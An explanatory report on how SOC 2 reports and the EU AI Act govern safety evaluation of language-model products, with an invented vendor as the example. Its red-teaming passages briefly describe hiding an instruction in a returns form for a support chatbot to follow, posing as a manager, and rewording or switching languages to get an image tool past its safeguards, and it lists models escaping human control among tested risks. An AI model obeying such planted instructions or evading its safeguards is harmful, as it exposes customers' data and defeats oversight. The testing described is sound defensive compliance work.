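# Safety Evaluation as a Compliance Requirement: SOC 2, the EU AI Act and Enterprise Purchasing of Language Model Systems

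## What SOC 2, the EU AI Act and a safety evaluation each are

A company that sells software running on a language model (a program that learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) will eventually have to prove that somebody tested the software and recorded the results. In Europe the demand comes from the AI Act, a law that the European Union adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. It also comes from customers, whose purchasing departments often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. In this report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a service company looks after its systems and its customers' data. A safety evaluation is the testing itself, a planned test of whether a model or system behaves harmfully, unreliably or insecurely, with a recorded result.

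### The model developer, the vendor and the buyer

A language model used at work usually involves three organisations. The model developer trains the model and sells access to it, the vendor builds a product on that model, and the buyer uses the product. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the vendor a "provider" of an AI system, and the buyer a "deployer". Under the Act's definitions, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, a provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority, except for private and non-professional use. One company can hold several of these roles. A model developer that sells its own chatbot is also a vendor, and a bank that builds an assistant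 for its own staff is both vendor and buyer.

Odell, an invented American software company with customers in the European Union, will serve as the example throughout. It sells a chatbot that answers customer-support questions for online shops, and an assistant that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. Both products send text through a programming interface to a model that another company trained, and get text back.

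The developer of that model knows the most about the model and the least about its use. It holds the training data and the model's internal parameters, and it can test versions that outsiders will never see, but it does not know that Odell will ask the model to rank nurses for a hospital in Lyon. Odell's engineers wrote the instructions that accompany every request and chose the documents that the chatbot consults. They can test both products whole, as often as Odell is willing to pay for, but they see only the underlying model's replies and whatever the developer publishes. The hospital sees even less of how the system works, but only the hospital has the real applicants and finds out how the people it hired perform.

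The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reports that AI developers rarely give outsiders access to check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. In the article, Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, expects independent reviews of how a system functions to take place mostly at the companies that develop it. She thinks reviews at the companies that use it may look more at governance, roughly who may use the system and who answers for it. Robert Seamans of New York University describes a large employer that wants assurance that its résumé software does not systematically favour or disfavour protected groups. Odell's hospital is in much the same position, and no single party can provide that assurance alone, because the ranking depends on the developer's model, Odell's instructions and the hospital's applicants.

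### Benchmarks, red-teaming and product tests

The simplest kind of safety evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. For example, a developer might send its model 1,000 requests for help with crimes and count the refusals. If the model refuses 970, it scores 97%, and the developer can run the same requests on next year's model and compare the scores. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they cover only what their makers thought to include, and if the questions were in a model's training data, its score may overstate how safe it is.

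In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, changing their approach as they learn what works rather than following a fixed list of tests. Odell might give two testers three days to make the support chatbot reveal another customer's order or promise a refund that the shop's rules forbid. One tester poses as the shop's manager. The other hides an instruction in a returns form, hoping the chatbot will later read and follow it. At the end, Odell has a list of the attacks that succeeded, with the steps to repeat them. An empty list would be harder to interpret, because the chatbot might resist such attacks or the testers might have missed ones that work.

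A test of the finished product checks whether the whole thing does its job acceptably. For the ranking assistant, Odell could take 200 old applications, make a copy of each with only the applicant's name changed, and compare the ranks. If applicants drop several places when their names suggest a different sex or ethnic origin, something is wrong. The fault may be in the model or in Odell's instructions, and only a test of the complete product would catch both. The AI Act likewise defines a system's "performance" in terms of its ability to achieve its intended purpose, as Eduverse records. A good benchmark score from the developer is therefore weak evidence about the assistant, because a model that refuses to help burglars can still rank applicants differently based on their surnames.

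### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly, without national legislation. It sorts uses of AI by risk and assigns duties by role. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on a longer list of high-risk uses, requires openness towards the people affected by some others, and leaves most of the rest alone. Odell's two products fall into different categories. The law firm Cooley, in its account of the 2026 amendments, says the disclosure duty for chatbots applies from 2 August 2026. It lists employment decisions among the high-risk uses, whose duties begin on 2 December 2027. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which began in August 2025.

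The same model from the same developer can be part of both a lightly regulated product and a heavily regulated one, because the Act classifies a product by its intended purpose. The vendor's sales materials help define that purpose, along with its instructions and technical documentation. If Odell's salespeople start pitching the support chatbot as a way to screen applicants, they may move it into the high-risk class even though its code hasn't changed.

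The Act covers vendors that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are established, so having no office in Europe does not exempt Odell. It also covers vendors and buyers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. A recruitment agency in Boston that uses Odell's assistant to draw up a shortlist for an employer in Munich is therefore probably covered too. The Act does not cover testing before a product goes on the market, unless the vendor tests in real-world conditions. Odell can try out an early version of the assistant on old applications in its own office without taking on the duties that come with selling it.

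### SOC 2 in brief

No law requires a SOC 2 report, and TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* correctly calls the standard voluntary, but that is little help to a company in Odell's position. In a Journal of Accountancy podcast interview, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, calls SOC 2 a "market imperative" for companies that handle other companies' data, which is closer to commercial reality.

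A committee of the AICPA sets the Trust Services Criteria, the list of outcomes the accountant uses to judge a company's controls (its rules and procedures). The current criteria date from 2017. The AICPA is consulting on a replacement that mentions AI, and comments close on 15 January 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The current criteria fall into five categories. The middle column below condenses the definitions in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), and the examples on the right are invented.

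| Category | What the controls should achieve | An example at Odell |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage | Only four engineers can open applicants' files |
| Availability | Systems that are up and usable as the company's objectives require | A second server takes over when the chatbot's first one fails |
| Processing integrity | Processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | Every application a recruiter uploads enters the ranking, once |
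| Confidentiality | Protection of information that the company must keep to a limited circle | Odell deletes a shop's unpublished price list when the contract ends |
| Privacy | Proper handling of personal information, from collection to disposal | Applicants can see and correct what Odell holds on them |

Falk (2023), in *The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained*, states that Security is the only compulsory category. The AICPA text has nearly the same effect. It formally allows an accountant to report on any category alone, but the common criteria that make up the whole of Security apply to all five categories. The other four are optional, including processing integrity, which comes closest to covering how a model behaves because it concerns whether a system achieves its purpose.

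Reports also come in two types. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they worked throughout a period, and it lists the accountant's tests and their results. *SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm PBMares, gives the usual period as six to twelve months. Suppose Odell requires a second engineer to approve every change to the ranking assistant's instructions. For Type 1, the accountant checks that this rule exists and would work if people followed it. For Type 2, the accountant might pick 25 changes from the past year and ask to see the approval for each.

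One example of a Type 1 report comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs automated tests of models, for Security only. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 to meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The conclusion also assumed that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, met its own responsibilities, and the auditor did not examine Amazon's services. The report describes how METR controls access to the platform and what sort of data the platform holds, but it does not cover how any model behaved in METR's tests or whether those tests are good.

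### Legal duty, attestation, certificate and a company's own statement

A vendor might advertise on its website that it is "SOC 2 certified and AI Act compliant". There is no such thing as SOC 2 certification, and the claim of AI Act compliance is only the vendor's own assertion.

A legal duty comes from a legislature, here the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. Because it is an obligation, Odell cannot show it to a buyer as evidence of anything. DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act* summarises the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk rules, with small and medium-sized companies facing whichever figure is lower. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request from a national authority or a notified body (an outside assessor with official standing under the Act) is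 a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* lists a separate regime of fines for model developers.

An attestation is a professional's signed opinion on what somebody else claims. A licensed certified public accountant (CPA) must sign a SOC 2 opinion, and Pawlicki equates its level of assurance with that of a financial statement audit. That level is high, but it is only "reasonable assurance". METR's auditor warns of human error and of people bypassing the controls, so an opinion can be wrong even if nobody lied. Pawlicki also describes allegations that some software vendors draft boilerplate reports for accountants who never performed an examination. An accountant who signs one is likely to face problems in peer review, in which the profession inspects its members' work, and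 anyone who signs without a licence is breaking state law. In *System and Organization Controls*, the AICPA promises to act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants. Even an honest and thorough SOC 2 report would not establish that Odell obeys the AI Act, since accountants generally do not use the Trust Services Criteria to report on compliance with laws.

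Certificates come from certification bodies, which check an organisation against a published standard and answer to an accreditation body. They can withdraw a certificate if they find that the company misled them. The usual example of such a standard is ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management. arc42's *SOC 2* explains that ISO/IEC 27001 leads to a certificate, while SOC 2 leads to a report. The two are easy to confuse because SOC reports come with a logo that looks very like a seal. The AICPA's *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026) offers a logo to any service company with a SOC 1, SOC 2 or SOC 3 report from a licensed accountant. (SOC 1 concerns controls that affect customers' financial reporting, and SOC 3 is a shorter version of SOC 2 for the general public.) A buyer who sees the logo knows that a report exists, but has to ask for the report to learn which categories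 it covers and what the accountant concluded.

Everything else is the company's own statement, such as its security page, published test results and answers to a buyer's questionnaire. A false statement in a contract gives the buyer a legal claim, one in an advertisement may break the law on misleading advertising, and one in a reply to an AI Act authority risks a fine for misleading information. Some of the company's own statements look more official than they are, such as the CE marking, which already appears on toys and kettles across Europe and will also go on high-risk AI systems. The Act defines it as a marking by which the provider itself indicates that the system conforms.

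A SOC 2 report also includes a written assertion by the company's management, and the accountant judges the company against what it has promised its customers in contracts, service agreements and public notices. If Odell has never promised anyone that its assistant ranks applicants fairly, the accountant has little reason to check whether it does, and Odell can receive a favourable opinion without that check.

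## Working out which AI Act duties apply, and from what date

Odell has to classify its products itself. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider is responsible for the assessment and national authorities supervise it. Those authorities and a Commission help desk will answer questions in doubtful cases.

For each product, Odell asks whether the Act bans the use, whether the use counts as high-risk, whether an exemption applies and whether the product triggers any disclosure duties. If the use is banned, the other questions don't matter. Otherwise, more than one set of duties can apply, so a high-risk chatbot may also have to tell people they are talking to a machine. Odell also needs the current text of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) merges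 the July changes into the full Act, whereas older copies lack the newest ban and give the wrong start dates for high-risk systems.

### Banned uses, and the new ban on sexual imagery

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that Article 5 now bans. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025. They cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and building face databases by indiscriminate scraping. They also cover inferring emotions at work or school, using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

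Neither of Odell's products does any of this. But if Odell added a feature to the ranking assistant that scored recorded interviews for nervousness, using the applicant's face or voice, it would probably break the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend to recruitment. The ban doesn't cover a support chatbot that recognises an angry customer from typed words, because the customer is not at work and the same guidelines limit the ban to biometric data.

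The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban extends beyond the obvious target, apps that undress people in photographs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which contains the July amendments, prohibits vendors from selling a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless the system has adequate safeguards.

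Almost any capable tool for generating or editing pictures of people fits that description, so whether its vendor may sell it in the EU depends on its safeguards. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and the vendor must correct misuse that it observes or others report. The amendments' recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and finished images, and detecting abuse. Such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

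Article 5 does not require a vendor to red-team an image tool, but a vendor with no test results would struggle to show that its safeguards work. In a sensible test, people would try to get the tool to undress consenting colleagues in photographs, first by asking directly and then by rewording the request, switching languages or making a series of innocent-looking edits. Foreseeable ways around the safeguards also count, unless they need significant technical modification. If 12 of 2,000 attempts succeeded, it is unclear whether that would be good enough, because the Act gives no number and the article's "reliably prevent" sounds stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce".

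Tests for child abuse material are harder still, because producing it is itself a crime. The recitals list red-teaming among the activities that a defence under national law may cover, so a vendor should check the law where its testers work before testing starts.

Buyers break the new ban only if they use a system to make the forbidden material. Odell's products produce only text, so the ban does not apply to either.

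### Two routes into the high-risk class

Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. Since the July amendments, a system that serves only convenience or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A voice assistant that explains the menus of an infusion pump would probably not count, but one that sets the dose would. This part of the Act largely no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery regulation by August 2028.

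Annex III, the other route, lists uses rather than products. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Odell's ranking assistant therefore falls under this entry.

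Answering questions about parcels and refunds is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the support chatbot is not high-risk. However, Odell could lose that status by describing the chatbot carelessly. According to the draft guidelines, if a vendor presents a system as suitable for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the vendor's examples or advertising promote it. For example, if Odell's terms forbade recruitment but a customer story on its website praised a garden centre for screening seasonal staff with the chatbot, the story would probably count for more.

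This reading is harder on makers of general assistants, because a company that advertises its chatbot for any office task would have to either exclude recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses throughout its materials or accept the high-risk duties.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still treats them as a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national authorities are likely to follow. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. A consultation ran until 23 July, and the final version is due by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

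### The exemption for minor tasks

Annex III would catch many trivial tools if nothing limited it. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
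- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Odell's sales team therefore could not rely on the last condition by arguing that the assistant only prepares a shortlist and the recruiter decides. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by their suitability for a job is clearly profiling.

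The rule makes sense because the exemption assumes that a human still forms the judgement, and a profile is already a judgement about somebody. If 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 20 applications, the assistant has in effect rejected the other 380. A filter that checks only whether a nurse's application contains a licence number is harder to classify. It evaluates very little about her and may not be profiling, but it can still end her application, so Odell would have trouble showing that it does not influence the outcome.

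A vendor that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, enter the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to a national authority on request. The July amendments removed the summary of that reasoning, among other things, from the database entry. Outsiders can still see that a vendor has claimed the exemption and under which condition, but they can no longer read why. If an authority finds that a vendor misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties, it can fine the vendor.

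### Telling people about AI, and marking its output

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and it gives duties to both vendors and buyers. Vendors must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Vendors of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a way software can detect. Buyers that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people must tell them so. Buyers must also disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

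Both vendor duties apply to Odell's support chatbot. A notice at the start of each conversation satisfies the first. Odell should not count on the exception for obvious cases, since a shop may well give the chatbot a human name and a photograph.

Marking the text is more difficult. One method slightly alters the model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can find. But Odell does not control how the model chooses words, and a two-sentence reply about a parcel is too short to hold much of a pattern. Odell can ask the developer what marking the model already applies and attach a machine-readable label to each message, though the label is lost when somebody copies the words elsewhere. Article 50 requires marking to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, which probably excuses some of these limitations, but not a failure to try.

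The ranking assistant does not talk to applicants, and recruiters know what they are using, so it needs no notice of that kind. The marking duty probably covers the short explanation it writes for each rank. Once the high-risk rules begin, the hospital will also have to tell applicants that it uses the assistant in decisions about them.

*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. The duties began 13 days later. A separate code of practice covers how to mark and label AI output. The Commission published a first draft in December 2025 and planned to finish the code by mid-2026. Following the code gives no legal presumption of compliance. Under the July amendments, the Commission assesses whether adherence is enough to satisfy Article 50, and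 can impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. A vendor that wants to rely on the code should therefore look for that assessment as well as the code itself.

### When a company takes on somebody else's role

The provider of a high-risk system carries most of the duties, and a buyer can become the provider without writing any software. Under Article 25, this happens when the buyer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that sells Odell's ranking assistant under its own brand becomes the provider, although a contract between the two companies can allocate the obligations differently.

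The change of purpose is the easiest one to make by accident. Suppose that in March 2028 a shoe shop in Ghent, which uses Odell's support chatbot, has 300 applicants for 10 jobs. Its manager puts the chatbot on the careers page and changes its settings so that it asks about experience and availability, scores the answers and rejects the weakest half of the applicants. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the exemption is unavailable because the chatbot now profiles people. Applicants are also entitled to know that they are talking to AI. Under Article 25, the shop has become the provider of a high-risk system, probably without anyone there realising it, and must complete the required testing, documentation and conformity assessment.

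Odell is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the shop, which under the July amendments can include providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. A vendor does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Odell has good reason to put this in its contracts, and the shop would then have to prove that software it cannot inspect is safe.

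The shop might still have a claim under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The only exception is for certain free and open-source components, so Odell arguably owes the shop such an agreement whatever its contract says about high-risk uses. It is also unsettled whether a manager who only pastes applications into an unmodified chatbot has changed its purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

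Odell could also take on a model developer's duties by retraining the model its products run on. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models.

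Ordinary retraining falls far below these thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If Odell trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of old applications, it would use about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one 5,000th of the lower threshold. A company that did exceed the applicable threshold would have to produce a developer's documentation, but only for its own modification.

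### The dates after the July 2026 amendments

The table combines the dates in the amended Act with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies from then | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty to support staff's knowledge of AI, which the July amendments softened | Odell trains the employees who work with either product |
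| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model developers | The developer of Odell's model must document it |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50, and enforcement of the rules already in application | The support chatbot must identify itself as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual imagery without consent and child abuse material; end of the grace period for marking output | Generative systems on the market before August 2026 must now mark their output |
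| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | The ranking assistant, unless the rule for existing systems protects it |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I | AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | An old recruitment system at a city council |

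If a vendor lawfully put a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant start date, the high-risk duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes its design. The July amendments clarify that this exemption covers a type and model, including copies sold later. If Odell sold the ranking assistant to one hospital in 2025, it can sell the same assistant to another in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties, provided the design has not changed. The bans still apply in full. The May draft of the guidelines gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the amended law moved it to the new start dates.

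The protection is of limited use to Odell. The original Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, and replacing the underlying language model could well count as one. Odell will eventually have to replace the model, because developers retire old ones. If Odell built the assistant for public authorities, which may include the hospital in Lyon, Odell must comply by August 2030 even if it changes nothing.

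### Why the high-risk duties are late

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. They postponed those duties by 16 months and those for Annex I products by 12 months. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. They conclude that keeping the original date would have raised vendors' costs without sufficient justification.

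According to the European Parliament timeline, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards, then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Vendors can comply without standards, but they have to decide for themselves what phrases like "appropriate" accuracy mean. A company of Odell's size would have paid lawyers a good deal for advice that was still uncertain.

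Civil society groups opposed the change from the start. In November 2025 more than a hundred organisations, including trade unions, signed a joint statement calling the Commission's wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The argument against the delay is that people applying for jobs, loans or benefits go without protection for longer because institutions and industry did not finish their preparations. In January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, expressed concern and asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible. They also objected to a Commission proposal to stop registering systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption. The final law kept registration in a shortened form.

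The rule for existing systems strengthens the critics' case, because it delays the duties for many products beyond the postponement itself. Under the old timetable, a ranking tool had to be on the market by August 2026 to qualify for protection. Now a vendor can launch one in November 2027 and have no duties under the high-risk rules until it redesigns the tool. Lawmakers did reject a looser proposal from the Commission, which would have started the duties once the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready, or on the present dates at the latest. The final law fixes the dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

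### Who supervises, and what a breach can cost

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, ordinarily including Odell's. The financial regulator normally supervises a bank's credit-scoring system. Because Odell has no office in the EU, it must appoint a representative there before it sells a high-risk system.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises model developers. Since the July amendments, it is also the only supervisor of many systems whose vendor, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions apply to products under Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. If the developer of Odell's model launches its own tool for ranking applicants, the AI Office will supervise that tool while a national authority supervises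 Odell's, even if both tools do the same job with the same model.

The AI Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, a designation that starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. If one of Odell's customers is a marketplace of that size and builds the support chatbot into its site, the AI Office would supervise Odell for that chatbot under the wording of Article 75. The Office can demand access to a system, inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate. National authorities generally still supervise buyers, unless the buyer belongs to the same corporate group as the vendor.

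The new ban carries the same maximum fine as the older ones, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that failing to mark AI output carries the same maximum fine as high-risk breaches, €15 million or 3%. The July amendments apply this lower maximum to breaches of the duties to cooperate under Article 25 as well.

Suppose Odell has 120 employees and a turnover of €20 million. As a medium-sized company, it faces the lower of the two figures, so it could pay at most €600,000 for breaching the high-risk duties and €1.4 million for a banned practice. The July amendments extended the lower limit to companies with up to 749 employees, except for banned practices. If Odell grew to 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would rise to €3 million for a high-risk breach and to €35 million for a banned practice, where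 the higher figure would apply.

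## What the model's developer must test, document and pass on

Odell's ranking assistant is high-risk, so Odell needs evidence about a model that another company built. The AI Act requires that company to document the model and, if it is among the most powerful, to test it for large-scale dangers. Most of the results go to the authorities, and the Act does not clearly entitle Odell to any test scores.

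### Two sets of documents

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties. The developer must keep documentation for the authorities, keep separate information for vendors, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A developer whose model was on the market before the duties began in August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

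Annex XI lists the minimum information the model's developer must document for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum it must pass on to vendors. The table compares the two, using *Annex XI* as published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and *Annex XII* as published by the European Commission.

| Subject | For the authorities | For vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
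| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs and outputs | Type and format | Type, format and maximum size |
| How to build the model into a product | Yes | Yes, with software versions and links to outside software |
| Training data | Type, origin, cleaning, quantity, how the developer got it, checks for bias | Type, origin and cleaning |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | Not listed |
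| Computing power and energy | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation results | Yes, in detail for models with systemic risk | Not listed |
| Red-teaming | For models with systemic risk | Not listed |

The developer gives the AI Office its set of documentation on request. National authorities can ask the Office to request information on their behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

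The vendor's set is useful for engineering. Suppose 400 nurses apply to the hospital in Lyon and each application runs to 1,500 tokens, for a total of 600,000. If the model accepts at most 200,000 tokens at a time, Odell must split the applications into at least four batches, because its own instructions also take up room. It must then check that a nurse's rank doesn't depend on her batch. The Annex XII information includes the size limit, but not how often the model misreads dates or follows instructions hidden in a CV.

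Odell has an argument for getting more information. Annex XII sets only a minimum, and Article 53 also requires information that gives vendors "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to meet their own duties. *Recital 101* gives the same reason. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and a developer could reply that a general warning about errors in long documents is enough. A one-sentence warning would hardly give anyone a good understanding, but the Act does not specify how many figures would be enough.

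The developer of a free and open-source model owes neither set of documents, unless the model has systemic risk. This exemption applies if the developer publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Odell could run any test it liked on such a model on its own computers, but nobody would have to explain the model to it.

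### Models with systemic risk

The Act's testing duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds this threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

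Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the class on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

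The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces four further duties for developers in this class:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming).
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

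The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers that include cyberattacks, models that escape human control and threats to fundamental rights. Unfair hiring might count as a threat to fundamental rights if it happened on a large enough scale, but most of this testing does not check for it.

### The Code of Practice, from framework to model report

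The details of how to evaluate a model are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not in Article 55. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer first writes a framework describing how it will assess and control the risks of its models. The framework defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and lists the safeguards required at each level. It also specifies when the developer will run tests during development. The developer must finalize the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and review it at least once a year.

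Next the developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escaping human control, carrying out cyberattacks, and manipulating people on a large scale. It must also look for other risks its particular model might pose, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a person with little training using the model to break into a water company's network.

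The evaluations then test how plausible these scenarios are. They may include question sets, red-teaming, simulations, and experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not bring it out. The Code therefore calls for serious "elicitation", in which testers give the model the tools, prompts and extra training that a capable attacker might use. Testers may also turn off the refusals that ordinary users would meet, so a high score on such a test does not mean the public version will do the same thing.

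Both the developer's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model. The Code exempts the developer from outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. Testers need enough access and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The developer compares the results with the risk levels in its framework, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. If the risk is acceptable, the developer explains why in a model report, which it generally sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report contains the evaluation results, any reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so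 that the Office can see what counted as a pass.

A report can go out of date even if the model stays the same, for instance when a new tool lets the model do something it could not do during testing. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think its case for release no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with limited exceptions.

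The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to send a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or rights.

Developers do not have to give Odell any of these documents. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercially sensitive material. The transparency chapter helps Odell more, because signatories commit to answering vendors' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

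### Developers that signed, and those that didn't

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July that it would not sign the Code.

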